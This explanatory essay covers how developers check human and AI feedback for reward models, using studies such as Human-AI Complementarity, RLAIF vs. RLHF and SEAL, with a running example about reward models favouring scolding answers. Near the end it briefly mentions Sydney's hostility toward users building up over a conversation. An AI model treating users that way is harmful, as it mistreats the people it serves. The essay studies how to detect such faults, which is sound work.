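Raters and AI judges make different mistakes, so a developer can divide the work between them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind by checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They ran an AI judge that searched the web 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as the judge's answer and the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they sent the sentence to people.

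| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI judge | 87.7% |
| The AI judge, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI judge had found | 91.3% |

People did better than the AI judge on the 280 uncertain sentences, with 71.3% accuracy against 60.5%, even though they did worse overall. The developer needs people for only 15% of the sentences. In the worked budget, collecting three labels on 15% of the 100,000 pairs would cost $112,500 instead of $750,000, though running the AI judge 50 times on every pair would add to that cost.

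Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help for the raters judging the uncertain sentences. Showing raters the AI judge's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as raters improved with practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep measuring whether the help was still useful.

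The gain from dividing the work may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. A bigger limitation is that people see only the items on which the judge is unsure. Based on the figures, the judge was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and no rater would have caught those mistakes. If a judge confidently preferred scolding answers, raters wouldn't see those verdicts either. Sending people a small random sample of the confident verdicts would help catch such errors.

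### Replacing raters with a model

AI feedback replaces people with a model for much of the rating. Constitutional AI, for example, kept human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, it used a model both to rewrite replies for the assistant to imitate and to make the choices that trained the reward model.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared AI feedback with human labels. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those from a model that had only imitated examples. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. The paper estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

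Labelling all 100,000 pairs would cost $25,000 at a tenth of the worked budget's $2.50 per pair. Mistakes would also be cheaper to correct. If the developer changed its policy on moralising, it could rewrite the judge's instructions and relabel every pair for $25,000. With human raters, finding and relabelling 5,000 pairs would cost roughly $79,000.

Some preference pairs can be made without anyone judging the answers. Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with a requirement and once without it, and treating the answer written under the requirement as the better one. A developer could do the same for tone by asking for a courteous answer and a scolding one with the same advice. The labels would be correct because of how the pairs were made, but only for the kind of scolding a model writes on request, which may be cruder than the scolding in ordinary answers. The developer would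 also learn nothing about what users find rude.

### Does AI feedback remove rater error or copy it?

AI feedback can remove much of the random error in human ratings, but it can copy the errors that raters share, because the models that provide the feedback have usually been trained at least partly on human ratings.

An AI judge can even make a shared error worse. Suppose it learns from the earlier pool of raters, in which 54% of labels favoured scolding. If it always picks the answer it scores higher, all of its labels will favour scolding. A developer can avoid this by recording the judge's probability of 54% instead of its choice, but this only preserves the original split and doesn't correct the raters' error.

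AI judges also have biases, such as GPT-4's preference for its own answers. But a judge may recognise a fault even if it doesn't penalise it when asked for an overall preference, so developers worried about scolding should ask the judge about it explicitly.

Evidence that AI judges do well on one task may not apply to another. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI judge was 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the typical rater at judging facts, but it had a search engine to help, and the raters were not selected for skill at checking facts. The study provides little evidence about whether an AI judge would notice condescension.

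*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model with GPT-4 Turbo, used as an AI labeller, on Anthropic's public preference data, and found that the two often disagreed with the same human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training on those data, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed both times.

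The raters may have been wrong about those pairs, or the two models may share a bias, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Revel and colleagues suspect that the models represent helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways, but they could not test this because they had no access to the pre-training data. Until people who know the developer's standard recheck such pairs, agreement between two models is weak evidence that the human label is wrong.

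### Scoring criteria written by experts

Developers can also use the expert-written checklists known as rubrics, which an AI judge applies point by point. For the question about rice, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that reheating won't make the rice safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises throwing it away | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to store leftovers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
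| Scolds or belittles the user | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 9 | 5 |

Unlike a preference label, this score shows why answer B lost. OpenAI's largest grader had an overall error rate of 8.8% on judgmental language. If the judge misses scolding in 8.8% of the answers that contain it and wrongly reports it in 8.8% of those that don't, the average gap between the answers falls from 4 points to 3.3, which is still large.

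Anything missing from the list has no effect on the score, so without the last row both answers would earn 9 points. Criteria for professional tasks are expensive to write, but a developer can write the row about scolding once and attach it to every prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards work similarly for refusals. Training may still favour rudeness that the judge fails to recognise, such as sarcasm, so people need to read some of the high-scoring answers.

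### Comparing polite and scolding answers

Developers can find some faults in the reward model before using it to train the language model. The most direct check is to write a polite and a scolding version of the same answer and see which scores higher.

A useful test would cover a few hundred questions on different subjects. The average alone could mislead, because a reward model might score polite answers higher in general but scolding ones higher on health and safety, where a scolding resembles a firm warning. A scolding also makes an answer longer, and reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so the polite version needs a harmless sentence of about the same length. Lambert notes that the beginning of an answer can have a disproportionate effect on preferences, so scoldings are worth testing at both the start and the end.

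Even small gaps matter, because training can turn them into large changes in behaviour. The developer could add a flattering version of each answer to make sure a reward model that penalises scolding doesn't also reward flattery.

### Counting traits in the ratings

If the reward model favours scolding, one way to find out whether it learned this from the raters is to count how often they chose the scolding answer when only one of the two answers scolded. Suppose they did so in 540 of 1,000 such pairs. The developer would also need to consider which answer in each pair was more accurate, because raters may have chosen some scolding answers for their accuracy rather than their tone.

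| More accurate answer | Pairs | Raters chose the scolding answer |
|---|---|---|
| The scolding one | 600 | 450 (75%) |
| Neither | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| The polite one | 300 | 45 (15%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

These raters slightly dislike scolding. The more accurate answer wins 85% of the time when it is the polite one, but only 75% when it is the scolding one. Scolding answers win more often overall because they happen to be more accurate in twice as many pairs. Retraining the raters would be a mistake. The developer would do better to collect more pairs in which the polite answer is more accurate, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward scolding instead of accuracy.

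A model can cheaply tag most of the answers for the count if people check a sample of its tags.

### What SEAL found in a reward model

Revel and colleagues used a more general form of this count to study what a reward model had learned. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag the answers in Anthropic's 160,800 public pairs for 19 traits, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the reward model's scores to the equation

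score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is 1 if the answer has a trait and 0 if it doesn't. Each β estimates how much that trait adds to the score when the other traits stay the same, and α allows for differences between prompts. The researchers did this for two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both were trained on other datasets, and one was also trained on Anthropic's data.

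Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the first model but raised it by 2.09 in the second. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on raters' choices thus taught the model much of what Anthropic wanted, though it still scored answers higher just for being eloquent.

The second model ranked 74% of the pairs as the raters had, up from 57% for the first. The 26% it ranked differently included 8% that the first model had ranked as the raters did. Not all of this disagreement is a fault in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell the answers apart either in the pairs they read themselves.

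The researchers also tested the effect of tone by having another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the traits they tracked, only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected answer rose by 13%. They apparently rose by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive, although the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about which answer this figure describes.

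This reward model therefore favoured a positive tone, the opposite of what the claim about scolding would predict. But positive sentiment is only a rough measure of courtesy, since a warning about spoiled rice can be polite without being cheerful. The reward models were also small, with 435 million parameters each, and Revel and colleagues found that some tags changed when a different model assigned them.

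### A short trial

The last check uses the reward model to pick among real answers. The developer has the language model write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, keeps the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest, and counts how many of the kept answers contain scolding. This needs no reinforcement learning, and one person can read the 500 kept answers in about eight hours, at a minute each.

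Suppose the language model scolds in 2% of its answers. If tone doesn't affect the reward model's scores, about 2% of the kept answers will scold. If the reward model always scores scolding answers highest, about 28% will, because that is the chance that at least one of 16 answers scolds. A fault that was easy to miss in ordinary use would then appear in roughly 140 of the 500 kept answers.

The trial can only find behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Single questions would also miss hostility that builds up over a conversation, as Sydney's did, so some of the prompts should be long exchanges in which the user is already annoyed.
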